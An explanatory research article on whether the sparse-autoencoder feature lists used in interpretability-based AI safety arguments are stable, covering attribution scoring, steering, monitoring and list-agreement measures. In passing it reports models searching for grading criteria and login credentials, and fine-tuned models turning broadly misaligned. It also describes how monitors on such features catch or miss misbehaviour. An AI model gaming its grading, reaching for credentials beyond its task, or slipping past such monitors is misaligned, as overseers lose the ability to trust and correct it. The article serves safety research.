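# How stable are the attribution-ranked feature sets used in AI safety arguments?

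## How a ranked list of model features is made

An attribution-ranked feature set is a short list of the internal units of a language model that seem to contribute most to some behaviour, such as giving harmful medical advice or endorsing whatever the user already believes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside trained neural networks, make these lists by scoring every unit and keeping the highest scorers. Safety researchers then look at what these units respond to, strengthen or weaken some of them, and draw conclusions about why the model misbehaves and what would stop it. A second team using other prompts, another scoring formula or a retrained copy of the same tool might have ended up with different units. How often that happens has to be measured, and it depends on how the list is made.

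### Activations, autoencoders and features

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for every token, called an activation, which usually contains several hundred to several thousand numbers. The individual numbers seldom correspond to anything a person could name. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions in activation space, and fit in more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*). If so, each activation is a sum of a few directions from a very large set.

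A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover the stock. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer vector of coefficients, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder uses those coefficients to rebuild $x$. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a collection of SAEs for Google's open Gemma 3 models, write the two halves as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}.$$

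The vector $x$ has $n$ entries and $f(x)$ has $M$, where $M$ is far larger than $n$. Each column $d_j$ of $W_{dec}$ is a decoder direction. A feature, which many papers call a "latent", consists of a direction $d_j$ and an activation strength $f_j(x)$ on each token. The full set of $M$ features is the dictionary. The function $\sigma$ keeps the coefficients non-negative and helps keep most of them at zero. In the oldest design, it only sets negative values to zero, and a penalty on the size of the coefficients makes most of the others zero. TopK SAEs keep the $K$ largest coefficients and zero the others, while JumpReLU SAEs zero every coefficient below a threshold learned separately for each feature.

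Training minimises the squared distance between the activation $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, plus a sparsity penalty in the designs that use one. It rewards the SAE only for reconstructing activations sparsely, not for finding a "deception" feature, so any safety relevance its features have comes from the later steps.

The dictionaries in *Gemma Scope 2* have from about 16,000 to a million features. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) released dictionaries of 32,000 to 128,000 features for every layer of seven Qwen models. Templeton and colleagues built dictionaries of up to 34 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token. Nobody can inspect that many features by hand, which is why researchers want rankings.

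The rebuilding is also imperfect. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore carry the leftover along as a term of its own:

$$x = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j + b_{dec} + \varepsilon(x).$$

In their SAEs for a very small model, the error $\varepsilon(x)$ accounted for 1–15% of the variance of the activations. Anyone who switches off a feature has to decide whether to leave this error in place.

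### The procedure, in order

To make a ranked list of features, researchers train a dictionary, score each feature on each prompt, average the scores, sort the features, keep the top $k$, and test those. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) followed all these steps at OpenAI in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They studied a model that had learned from fine-tuning to give inaccurate health information and had become more broadly misaligned as a side effect.

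They typically use an SAE with two million features as the dictionary. To get scores specific to the misbehaviour, they took prompts that sometimes led to a misaligned answer and sometimes to an acceptable one, and sampled the model until they had 35 pairs, each with one answer of each kind to the same prompt. A feature's score on a pair was its estimated contribution to the misaligned answer minus its estimated contribution to the acceptable one. They averaged each feature's scores over the tokens of the prompt and over the pairs, sorted the features by average score, and kept the top 100.

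Dupre la Tour and Mossing then tested the 100 features by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation while the model runs. *Qwen-Scope* writes this as $h' = h + \alpha d$, where a positive $\alpha$ amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. They suppressed each feature in the misaligned model, or amplified it in a separate well-behaved one, then sampled new completions and had GPT-5 grade them for misalignment.

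The list is cut off before steering because steering takes the most work. It requires generating and grading a batch of completions for each feature, which is impractical for two million features. With a cutoff of 100, a feature ranked 101st is not tested and so can't be used in the safety argument, however strongly it would have steered the model.

Why score by contribution, when activation strength is easier to get? Some groups do use activations. The Qwen Team describes choosing features by the difference in their average activation between texts that show a property and texts that lack it, and OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* orders features by how much their activation changed during fine-tuning. The trouble is that a feature can be very active and make no difference to the output. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet an unfinished sentence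 about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features for California and for the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five that mattered most to the answer "Sacramento", yet by activation strength they stood 97th and 70th. (They call the example somewhat cherry-picked.)

### Ablation effect and its gradient approximation

The most direct way to measure a feature's contribution is to remove it. Let $L$ be the model's loss on a piece of text, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the tokens that follow; low probability gives high loss. Replace the feature's activation strength $f_j$ on one token by some reference value $r$, leave every other feature and the error term alone, and the activation moves from $x$ to $x + (r - f_j)\,d_j$. The ablation effect is the resulting change in loss:

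$$\Delta L_j = L\big(x + (r - f_j)\,d_j\big) - L(x).$$

A positive value means that the model assigned the text a lower probability without the feature, so the feature helped produce it. Zero ablation sets $r = 0$, and mean ablation sets $r$ to the feature's average over some body of text. Resample ablation draws $r$ at random from the values the feature takes elsewhere, and patching takes $r$ from a second prompt that differs from the first in one detail, such as "The teachers" instead of "The teacher".

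Papers define a feature's importance slightly differently. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) defines it as the rise in loss under zero ablation, but drops the error term by running the model on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ both before and after the ablation. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) keeps the error term.

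Every ablation needs its own run of the model. With 300 active features per token, a prompt of 100 tokens would take some 30,000 runs to ablate each feature at each position, and that is one prompt. The way around this is calculus. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation, that is, the vector of rates at which $L$ rises as each entry of $x$ increases. For a small step $\delta$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives $L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g \cdot \delta$. Put in the step that ablation makes, $\delta = (r - f_j)\,d_j$, and

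$$\Delta L_j \approx (r - f_j)\,(g \cdot d_j).$$

The first-order attribution score is the change in feature $j$'s activation times the gradient $g$ along the feature's direction $d_j$. Zero ablation sets the activation $f_j$ to zero, so the score is $-f_j\,(g \cdot d_j)$. The score for a whole prompt is the sum or average of the scores at its tokens.

This takes far less compute because $g$ does not depend on $j$. One forward pass gives all the activations and one backward pass gives the gradient at every token. Each feature then needs only a dot product and a multiplication. Nanda proposed the approximation in *Attribution Patching* for patching, where the second prompt also needs a forward pass, and estimated that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward one. The total therefore falls from 30,000 runs to the equivalent of three or four. Nanda meant the approximation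 as a way to generate hypotheses, and suggested checking the highest scores with real patching afterwards. Templeton and colleagues often used it this way, as a first filter before ablation.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing use a projection variant that ignores the encoder and measures how far the activation itself extends along $d_j$, relative to the average activation $\bar{a}$. A token with activation $a$ contributes $-(g \cdot d_j)\,((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d_j)$. Under the zero-ablation formula, a feature that is inactive on a prompt scores zero there, and since almost all features are inactive on any given token, a feature's average may depend on only a handful of prompts. Under the projection variant, nearly every feature gets a nonzero score on every prompt.

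The approximation is good when the gradient stays roughly constant between $f_j$ and $r$. It fails where the loss has flattened out, which can happen when a feature has pushed the output so far that reducing it slightly changes nothing but removing it would change a great deal. One fix is to use integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between $f_j$ and $r$. Guo and colleagues compared gradient predictions with real single-feature ablations in four combinations of model and SAE. Among ablations with any effect, the predicted sign was right in 91–97% of cases. This doesn't establish that the ranking is correct, because two features with correctly signed scores can still be in the wrong order.

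### A toy ranking

Suppose a dictionary has four features, A to D, and a researcher scores them on three prompts using the zero-ablation formula. The gradient along feature B's direction is the same on every prompt, $g \cdot d_B = -0.2$. B is barely active on the first two prompts, with strengths of 0.1 and 0.2, but very active on the third, at 3.0, perhaps because of a single unusual word. Its scores are therefore 0.02, 0.04 and 0.60. The scores for A, C and D are made up rather than calculated.

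| Feature | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Mean of all three | Mean without prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.075 |

With all three prompts and $k = 2$, the ranked feature set is A and B. Without prompt 3, the set is A and C, and B ranks last. Dropping prompt 1 or prompt 2 instead leaves the set unchanged, although B then ranks above A. The model, the dictionary and every individual score are the same throughout.

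A researcher who kept all three prompts but ranked the features by their median attribution score would also have reported A and C.

### Chance and choice

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) explains in general terms what went wrong with feature B. The paper deals with circuit edges, the connections between a model's components, but its reasoning also applies to features. Researchers want to know a unit's expected score over all the inputs that the behaviour covers. They can't compute this, so they average over a finite sample and apply a selection rule to the averages. Because the rule either keeps a unit or drops it, a small change in an average near the cut-off can swap one unit for another.

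For SAE features, chance enters in four places.

The SAE has a seed, a number that fixes the random choices in its training run. In Delisle and Tan's default set-up, the seed sets both the SAE's initial weights and the order in which it sees its training data. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) isolated the seed's effect in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by training 96 SAEs on the same data with the same settings. Some of the *Gemma Scope 2* dictionaries are also available in versions trained with different seeds.

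The language model has its own training seed, which also sets initial weights and data order. Few people can afford to train a language model repeatedly to test the seed's effect, but *PolyPythias* (2025) provides small models at five sizes with ten seeds each, and *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares runs that differ only in initial weights and, separately, runs that differ only in data order. A safety argument about one deployed model can take that model's weights as given, so the training seed matters when the argument is also supposed to hold for the next model.

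The third source is the sample of prompts, as in the toy example. The fourth is the sampling of completions, since a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's 35 pairs are one of many possible samples, and the steered completions they sample for grading also vary by chance.

Some of these sources are easier to check than others. With new prompts or new completions, the dictionary stays fixed, so feature 4,017 is the same feature in both lists and the lists can be compared directly. A retrained SAE numbers its features differently and may not contain the same ones, so comparing lists first requires matching features between dictionaries. With a retrained language model, even the feature directions can't be compared directly, because each model develops its own internal coordinates.

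The analyst chooses the attribution method, the value that replaces an ablated feature, and the cut-off. Delisle and Tan take the top 50 features, while Dupre la Tour and Mossing take the top 100. Marks and colleagues keep every feature whose score exceeds a threshold in absolute value, so features that work against the behaviour can also qualify. The analyst also chooses whether to average scores across prompts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) select the top few per cent of units on each prompt separately, then keep those that recur in a given share of the prompts, such as half. Their units are attention heads, whole layer blocks and single neurons. Under a rule like that, one extreme prompt could not have put feature B on the list.

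Méloux and colleagues distinguish sensitivity to the sample, which they call "variance", from sensitivity to the method, which they call "robustness". A researcher can estimate the effect of chance by drawing repeated samples, averaging the results and reporting an error bar. There is no distribution of attribution methods to sample from, so a researcher who distrusts the choice of method can only try the alternatives and report what each one selects. Prompts fall partly under both headings, because chance determines which 35 pairs are drawn, but somebody decided beforehand what sort of prompt counts as an instance of the behaviour.

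## What safety arguments ask of a ranked feature list

How much an unstable ranking matters depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. A feature that tops one list and is missing from the next may still have all the effects reported for it, but a claim that the list is complete can fail because of a single omitted feature. OpenAI's latent attribution study is a good example because it covers both attribution scores and interventions, and ends with a surprising finding about one feature.

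### OpenAI's latent attribution study

In earlier work, OpenAI researchers looked for the features behind a misbehaviour by comparing a model before and after harmful fine-tuning, then steering with the features whose activation had changed most. Dupre la Tour and Mossing turned to attribution partly because a feature's activation is a poor guide to its effect, and partly because the comparison requires two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves. Attribution needs only one model, as long as it sometimes misbehaves and sometimes doesn't on the same prompt.

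Suppose one such prompt has a misaligned completion $C$ and an acceptable completion $C'$. Under the projection variant given earlier, feature $i$ scores $\delta_{i,t}(C) = -(g_t(C)\cdot d_i)((a_t-\bar{a})\cdot d_i)$ at prompt token $t$, where $g_t(C)$ is the gradient of the loss on $C$ at a middle layer. The ranking is based on the difference $\delta_{i,t}(C)-\delta_{i,t}(C')$.

A little algebra shows what this difference measures. A language model reads from left to right, so the activations on the prompt are the same whichever completion follows, and only the gradients differ:

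$$\delta_{i,t}(C)-\delta_{i,t}(C') = \big((a_t-\bar{a})\cdot d_i\big)\,\big((g_t(C')-g_t(C))\cdot d_i\big).$$

Since loss is negative log-probability, $g_t(C')-g_t(C)$ is the gradient of $\log\frac{p(C)}{p(C')}$, the log odds of the misaligned answer against the acceptable one. So the score estimates how much the feature, at its level on this prompt, shifts those odds towards the misaligned answer. If a feature raises the log-probability of both answers equally, perhaps because it handles English grammar, the two effects cancel out.

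The formula also limits what can appear on the list. A feature that activates only after the answer begins gets no score, because the average covers only prompt tokens. Anything that happens only at another layer also gets no score. If the prompt raises a feature that favours the acceptable answer, that feature gets a negative score and falls to the bottom of the ranking.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing multiply the gradient by the activation because the gradient alone picks out any feature that could make a completion more likely if someone turned it up, including features that are not active on the prompt. The product picks out features that could have this effect and were also active. For the same reason, they recommend scoring completions that the model itself produced, not ones that a person or another model wrote.

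The researchers used 35 pairs for the health-advice model. They also tried the method on a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't, and collected 148 pairs for it. Many of the top features in the health case looked relevant before any steering. The vocabulary tokens whose output vectors lie closest to each feature's direction included "outrage" for the feature ranked first, "murdering" for the second, "fraudulent" for the fourth and "satan" for the fourteenth.

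In both cases, they steered with the top 100 features by attribution, then with the top 100 by difference in activation between the misbehaving model and a separate well-behaved one. The attribution list contained more features that could push a model towards or away from the misbehaviour, and its features had a larger effect on average. They judged each feature's effect against the range that randomly chosen features typically produce.

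This is good evidence that attribution is the better filter. For the same amount of steering, a researcher finds more features that have an effect. But it doesn't show whether another 35 pairs would produce the same 100 features. The study describes one set of pairs for each misbehaviour, and averages over so few pairs have considerable sampling error.

The same feature came first in both rankings, which surprised the researchers. They named it the "provocative" feature. It also had the strongest effect of all the features they steered with, whether selected by attribution or by activation difference. It produced a 53% increase in misalignment in one case and a 40% increase in undesirable validation in the other. It activates most strongly on long political arguments and emotionally charged commentary, and steering with it makes a model write inflammatory, sometimes violent rhetoric.

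The dictionary has around two million features, so chance can't explain why the same one ranks first for both behaviours. Dupre la Tour and Mossing interpret this as a surprising convergence in how the model represents two seemingly unrelated behaviours. A less interesting possibility is that the formula gives certain directions high scores whatever the behaviour, for example directions close to the one along which activations vary most. The steering results count against this, because a feature that ranked first only through a scoring artefact would not be expected to have the strongest steering effect as well. They are weaker evidence against a third explanation, that overheated language appears in many kinds of bad answer and a grader will mark it down under either rubric.

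### Features chosen by activation or by meaning

Much of the best-known safety work with SAE features did not select them by attribution. The clearest case is the "misaligned persona" result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025). The paper studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad answers in one narrow area becomes malicious in unrelated ones. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice and insecure code, recorded the average activation of 2.1 million features on 44 test prompts before and after this training, and sorted the features by how much their activation had risen. They then steered with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The selection used no gradients, and only the steering tested whether features caused misalignment.

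The strongest feature, which ranked tenth, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues partly checked how stable their ordering was. They averaged it over nine misaligned models, but found that any one of them was enough to identify the most relevant features. When they replaced the test prompts with the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100. This is encouraging, though it concerns only the four strongest features, a ranking by activation, and a single SAE.

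Anthropic chooses features more informally in the reports it publishes with new models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that researchers used gradient attribution "in some cases" to find causally important features. The two largest uses of features in its account of the model's internals rely on other methods.

To monitor models during training, Anthropic first listed concepts to track, including deception, reward hacking (gaming the scoring of a task) and awareness of being tested. An automated pipeline wrote contrasting pairs of texts for each concept, and the researchers used activation contrast to select the corresponding features. They also added features they had noticed in individual transcripts.

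For the steering experiments on destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, the researchers tested SAE features that they expected to be relevant because of what the features seemed to mean. They also steered with vectors for emotions and personality traits, which don't come from an SAE. There was no ranking whose stability could be checked, but one can ask whether another researcher would have picked the same candidates.

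Anthropic's researchers had difficulty finding a clear correlation between a feature's causal effect under steering and the change in its activation over the later stages of training. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier sorted features by activation change, which is useful only to the extent that this change correlates with causal effect. The two results are compatible, since Wang and colleagues compared models before and after a short, narrow fine-tuning and warned that longer and broader training might call for other tools. But it would be rash to apply their method to a full training run.

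Anthropic's interpretability team has also been moving away from feature lists as an end in themselves. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a shift from decomposing models into components towards monitoring them and finding the root causes of misbehaviour. Some newer tools produce no features to rank. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. Their method helped in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

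### Four claims that a list might support

Suppose a team has its 100 features and has steered with each of them. It might go on to claim any of the following:

- *Capacity*: this feature can cause the behaviour.
- *Identity*: these features are the ones that cause it.
- *Completeness*: nothing important lies outside the list.
- *Monitoring*: a monitor on these features will catch the behaviour later.

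Now suppose a second team gets a substantially different list. What happens to each claim depends on why the lists differ.

| Claim | Different attribution method | Different prompts | Retrained SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Identity | Fails, unless the lists are equivalent | Fails, unless the lists are equivalent | Fails, unless the lists are equivalent |
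| Completeness | Fails if a newcomer matters | Fails if a newcomer matters | Fails if a newcomer matters |
| Monitoring | Survives if the monitor works on new data | In doubt | Survives while the old SAE stays in use |

### Capacity

Steering tests a direction $d$ in a particular model. If $B(\alpha)$ is the rate of misbehaviour when a researcher adds $\alpha d$ to the activations, the capacity claim is that for some $\alpha$ the change $B(\alpha)-B(0)$ is larger than random directions of the same size would produce. This claim doesn't depend on a ranking or a dictionary. If someone retrained OpenAI's SAE and found nothing like the provocative feature, adding the old direction to the same model would still produce tirades. The researchers used the ranking only to narrow the search, so that they didn't have to steer with all two million features.

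Only instability in the steering result can undermine the argument here. The effect might vanish on other test prompts or with another grader, and it might depend on the steering strength. Anthropic found an example of this dependence in a transcript where the model had searched for login credentials. Turning down a feature for unsafe and risky code made the model do its task by ordinary means. Turning the feature up also suppressed the search, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate steering increased the misbehaviour and stronger steering reduced it. A team that steers at only one strength could easily get the sign of the effect wrong.

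The best result out of 1,000 noisy measurements probably overstates the feature's true effect, so the top-ranked features need a second test with fresh completions. The toxic persona feature has passed a similar test, since it worked on several separately fine-tuned models.

Capacity is a modest thing to have shown, all the same. In a footnote to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the persona research, the researchers say that steering can feel like a "blunt instrument", because the strengths that produce misalignment sometimes also produce incoherent text. A direction that causes tirades when somebody forces it on a model may have little to do with why the model misbehaves when left alone. (The attribution score addresses that second question, but only approximately, and only on the prompts in the sample.)

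### Identity

The claim that these features are *the ones* means that the model and the behaviour determined the list, rather than the analyst's choices or luck. A quite different list that steers just as well refutes that claim, even if every feature on the first list has the effect reported for it. This holds whether the second list came from another formula, another 35 pairs or another SAE seed.

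Some differences are harmless. The top 100 features can change order while the set stays the same. A retrained SAE may also contain a near-copy of an old feature under a new number, or two features that together replace it. In either case, the claim about individual features no longer holds, but a claim about the direction or small set of directions they cover might still hold.

Readers of OpenAI's results can easily mistake evidence of what a feature can do for evidence that it is the feature responsible. In June 2025, Wang and colleagues reported that a toxic persona feature most strongly controls emergent misalignment. In December, OpenAI's study of helpful-assistant features put forward an "assistant persona" feature that bad-advice training suppresses, and OpenAI also reported the provocative feature that month. These claims about what each feature can do can all be true, but they conflict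 if each is read as identifying the feature responsible. Because the studies rank features differently, and perhaps use different models, the published results don't show how much of the difference comes from instability.

Wang and colleagues also found evidence against explaining the misbehaviour with any single feature. They compared the kinds of misbehaviour each feature produced under steering with the kinds each fine-tuned model showed. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any one feature.

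### Completeness

A list $S$ is complete if every feature outside it has a negligible effect. Steering with the features in $S$ measures their effects, but however strong those effects are, they provide no information about the two million features that nobody steered with.

In some cases, important features have ranked outside the top 100. Wang and colleagues steered with the top 1,000 features by activation increase, and the ten strongest ranked 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573. A cutoff of 100, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing later used with their attribution ranking, would have kept the four strongest but excluded the other six.

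The assistant persona feature is a worse case. The original study looked only at features whose activation had risen, so neither a different cut-off nor a rerun would have included it. OpenAI later steered with the 1,000 features at the other end of the same ordering, whose activation had fallen most. The assistant persona feature had fallen furthest, and restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with incoherence also below 1%. By that measure, it was the best of those 1,000 features for repairing the models.

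So recomputing a feature list can show that it is incomplete, but not that it is complete. If another formula, other prompts or another dictionary adds even one feature that steers the model's behavior, the original list was incomplete. Added features that have no effect don't count against it. But a list that stays identical over a hundred runs may omit the same features every time, because of the sign of the score, the choice of layer or the limits of the dictionary. Pairs of features that can substitute for each other are also easy to miss, since removing either one alone changes little.

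Steering with a random sample of unlisted features is a very slow way to rule out effective features outside the list. If a team steers with $n$ of them and none has an effect, the 95% upper limit on the share that do is about $3/n$. After 1,000 failures in a dictionary of two million, some 6,000 unlisted features could still be effective. Suppressing the whole list at once is a narrower test of whether the remaining features are enough to produce the behaviour on the tested prompts. When only one feature is suppressed, what remains is sometimes enough. OpenAI reports that subtracting the misaligned persona direction almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information.

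Developers need to claim that certain problems are absent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, claims that "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", and argues for this partly by appealing to the company's alignment assessment. If a developer based such a claim on having found and suppressed the features behind a misbehaviour, it would be assuming that it had found all of them.

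### Monitoring

A monitor depends on the prediction that its features will be active when the behaviour returns and mostly inactive otherwise. The features don't have to cause the behaviour, just as smoke doesn't have to cause a fire for a smoke detector to be useful. Anthropic's selection by activation contrast is therefore a reasonable choice for monitoring, not a poor substitute for attribution.

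Disagreement between attribution methods therefore does little harm, because two quite different sets of features might both trigger the alarm at the right time. It also doesn't matter that a retrained SAE would have different features, as long as the monitor keeps using the old one. This becomes a problem when a developer trains a new SAE for a new model and has to find the features again. Sensitivity to prompts is more worrying. If the list changes with every new sample of prompts, its features probably respond to something particular to those prompts, and the behaviour will come back on different prompts.

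The best result for monitoring comes from Wang and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad data. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the data was bad. Models at that level still scored zero on the ordinary misalignment test, which detected mild misalignment only when the mixture contained 25% bad health advice or 75% insecure code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems, and that model scored zero on the same test. The researchers therefore propose using the feature in an "early warning system". But the monitor compares a model's average activation with its average before fine-tuning, so it flags models, not individual answers. The researchers also already knew which behaviour they were looking for.

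Anthropic's monitor flags an individual transcript if the highest activation of a chosen feature falls in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A Claude-based pipeline then clusters the flagged transcripts, and people read the worst. High activation of a "strategic manipulation" feature led the monitor to flag a transcript in which Claude Mythos Preview searched the file system for its task's grading criteria. Such cases show that the monitor finds some misbehaviour. Measuring the share it misses would require running it on transcripts that other methods had already identified as bad.

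The system card's only comparison of this sort is not very reassuring. Anthropic built a probe for test awareness from contrasting prompts (a single direction, not an SAE feature) and found that it correlated only weakly with judgments based on written descriptions of the activations. The need for such monitors is also growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less written reasoning to check.

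## Measuring agreement between two ranked lists

Suppose a team ranks the features of one SAE twice, using two different samples of prompts, and keeps the top 100 each time. Both lists come from the same dictionary, so the team can count the features they share. Summarising the comparison in one number is harder, because the same two lists can score 99% on one measure and zero on another.

Researchers developed most of these measures to compare lists of other items, such as web pages or the columns of a medical dataset. The formulas also work for SAE features, since they use only the items' identities, ranks, signs and scores. But we can't predict how much lists of SAE features will agree from the levels of agreement measured on web pages.

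### Counting shared features

Let $A$ and $B$ be two sets of $k$ features that have $r$ features in common. Overlap at $k$ is the share of each list that also appears in the other, and the Jaccard index divides the shared features by all the features in either list:

$$O = \frac{r}{k}, \qquad J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{r}{2k - r}, \qquad O = \frac{2J}{1+J}.$$

The Jaccard index is lower than the overlap unless the lists are identical or share no features. A Jaccard index of 0.8 means that the lists share about 89% of their features, 0.56 means about 72%, and 0.33 means about half. A reporting threshold of 0.8 would therefore be stricter than requiring 80% overlap.

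The conversion requires sets of equal size. When researchers keep every feature above a score threshold, as Marks and colleagues do, the sizes usually differ, and $J$ can't exceed the smaller size divided by the larger. If 50 features pass the threshold on one sample of prompts and 100 pass on another, $J$ is at most 0.5, even if the larger set contains all 50. Comparing the top 50 from each sample shows whether the two rankings put different features at the top.

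With more than two lists, the usual approach is to average over all pairs. Méloux and colleagues report both the mean and the variance of the pairwise Jaccard index for circuit edges. The variance is useful because sets of lists that call for very different explanations can have the same mean. Suppose ten lists fall into two groups of five, with identical lists within each group and no features shared between groups. The mean Jaccard index is 0.44, the same as for ten lists that each share about 62% of their features with every other list.

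Some measures with similar names give different scores to lists that have nothing in common. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) compares methods that score the words of an input sentence. For each word that any method selected, it computes the share of methods that selected it, then averages these shares. When each method selects $k$ words, this average, called "agreement@k", equals $k$ divided by the number of distinct words selected, so two lists with no words in common score 0.5.

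### Order and sign

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods to explain predictions such as loan decisions. Their "features" are inputs to a model, such as salary or credit score, not SAE features. When asked what counts as disagreement between two explanations, 21 mentioned different top features, 19 different signs and 18 a different order. All but one thought the raw scores from different methods were not directly comparable.

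Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into four measures, each a fraction of $k$:

- *Feature agreement* counts the features in both top-$k$ lists, so it is the same as overlap at $k$.
- *Rank agreement* counts only those that also have the same rank in both lists.
- *Sign agreement* counts those whose scores have the same sign in both.
- *Signed rank agreement* requires the same rank and the same sign.

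In the toy ranking of features A to D, dropping prompt 1 swaps the top two features, A and B. Feature agreement at $k = 2$ is then 100%, but rank agreement is 0%.

Rank agreement is strict because one change can affect every position below it. If the top feature drops out of a list of 100, the other 99 each move up a place and a new feature takes the last one. Feature agreement is then 99%, but rank agreement is zero. Krishna and colleagues found that, on a dataset of criminal defendants, rank agreement fell as $k$ grew.

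Sign agreement is useful when researchers select features by absolute score, because a feature that promotes a behaviour on one sample of prompts and opposes it on another can appear in both lists. Researchers would then have reason to steer it in opposite directions, depending on which list they used. Sign agreement adds little to a ranking like OpenAI's, which keeps the highest signed scores, because nearly all the top scores are positive.

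### Correlation over the whole dictionary

A researcher might prefer to avoid the cut-off and compare the complete rankings. The usual tools are Spearman's $\rho$ and Kendall's $\tau$. If feature $j$ moves $\Delta_j$ places between two rankings of $N$ features without ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j \Delta_j^2}{N(N^2-1)}, \qquad \tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{N(N-1)/2}.$$

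Spearman's $\rho$ and Kendall's $\tau$ both equal 1 for identical rankings and average 0 for random ones. Krishna and colleagues also use pairwise rank agreement, the fraction of feature pairs that both lists put in the same order. It equals $(1+\tau)/2$, so it averages 0.5 for random rankings.

In *On the Use of Spearman’s Rho to Measure the Stability*, Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown prove that the average $\rho$ over a set of rankings depends only on the variance of each feature's rank, averaged over all features. Every feature counts equally in that average, which is a problem for ranked feature sets because the top 50 features make up only 0.3% of a dictionary of 16,384.

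Suppose two rankings of such a dictionary are identical except that the top 50 features swap places with the next 50. The two top-50 lists share no features, but $\rho$ is 0.9999997. If the top 50 instead swap places with the *bottom* 50, $\rho$ is still 0.96.

The same thing happens with real data. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, ranked about four million English Wikipedia pages by several measures of how central each page is in the network of links. Two of them, harmonic centrality and closeness, have a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.92, the highest for any pair, yet their top-20 lists share no pages. Harmonic centrality ranks the United States, the United Kingdom and World War II highest, while closeness ranks almost isolated pages highest, such as one for a rural district in Iran. The two measures agree almost exactly on 89% of pages, which is enough to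 produce the high correlation.

Vigna also found the reverse when comparing a ranking of pages by number of incoming links with a ranking by PageRank, Google's original measure of importance. The two top-20 lists share 18 pages, but $\tau$ is only 0.75. The lower ranks are mostly noise, and $\tau$ falls to 0.31 among pages with one or two incoming links.

Ties make this worse for SAEs, since inactive features all score zero under the zero-ablation formula. Suppose that both rankings have the same 1,000 active features, out of a dictionary of two million, and that all 1,000 have positive scores. If the software breaks ties by feature number, it puts the other 1,999,000 features in the same order both times. The correlation is then practically 1, even if the 1,000 active features are in random order. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, found the same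 kind of inflation when search-engine evaluations break ties by document ID.

Correcting for ties does not solve the problem. The standard tie-corrected version of $\tau$ leaves out pairs that tie in both rankings, but it still counts every comparison of an active feature with an inactive one as an agreement, so its value in this example would be about 0.9997. The researcher needs to leave out the inactive features.

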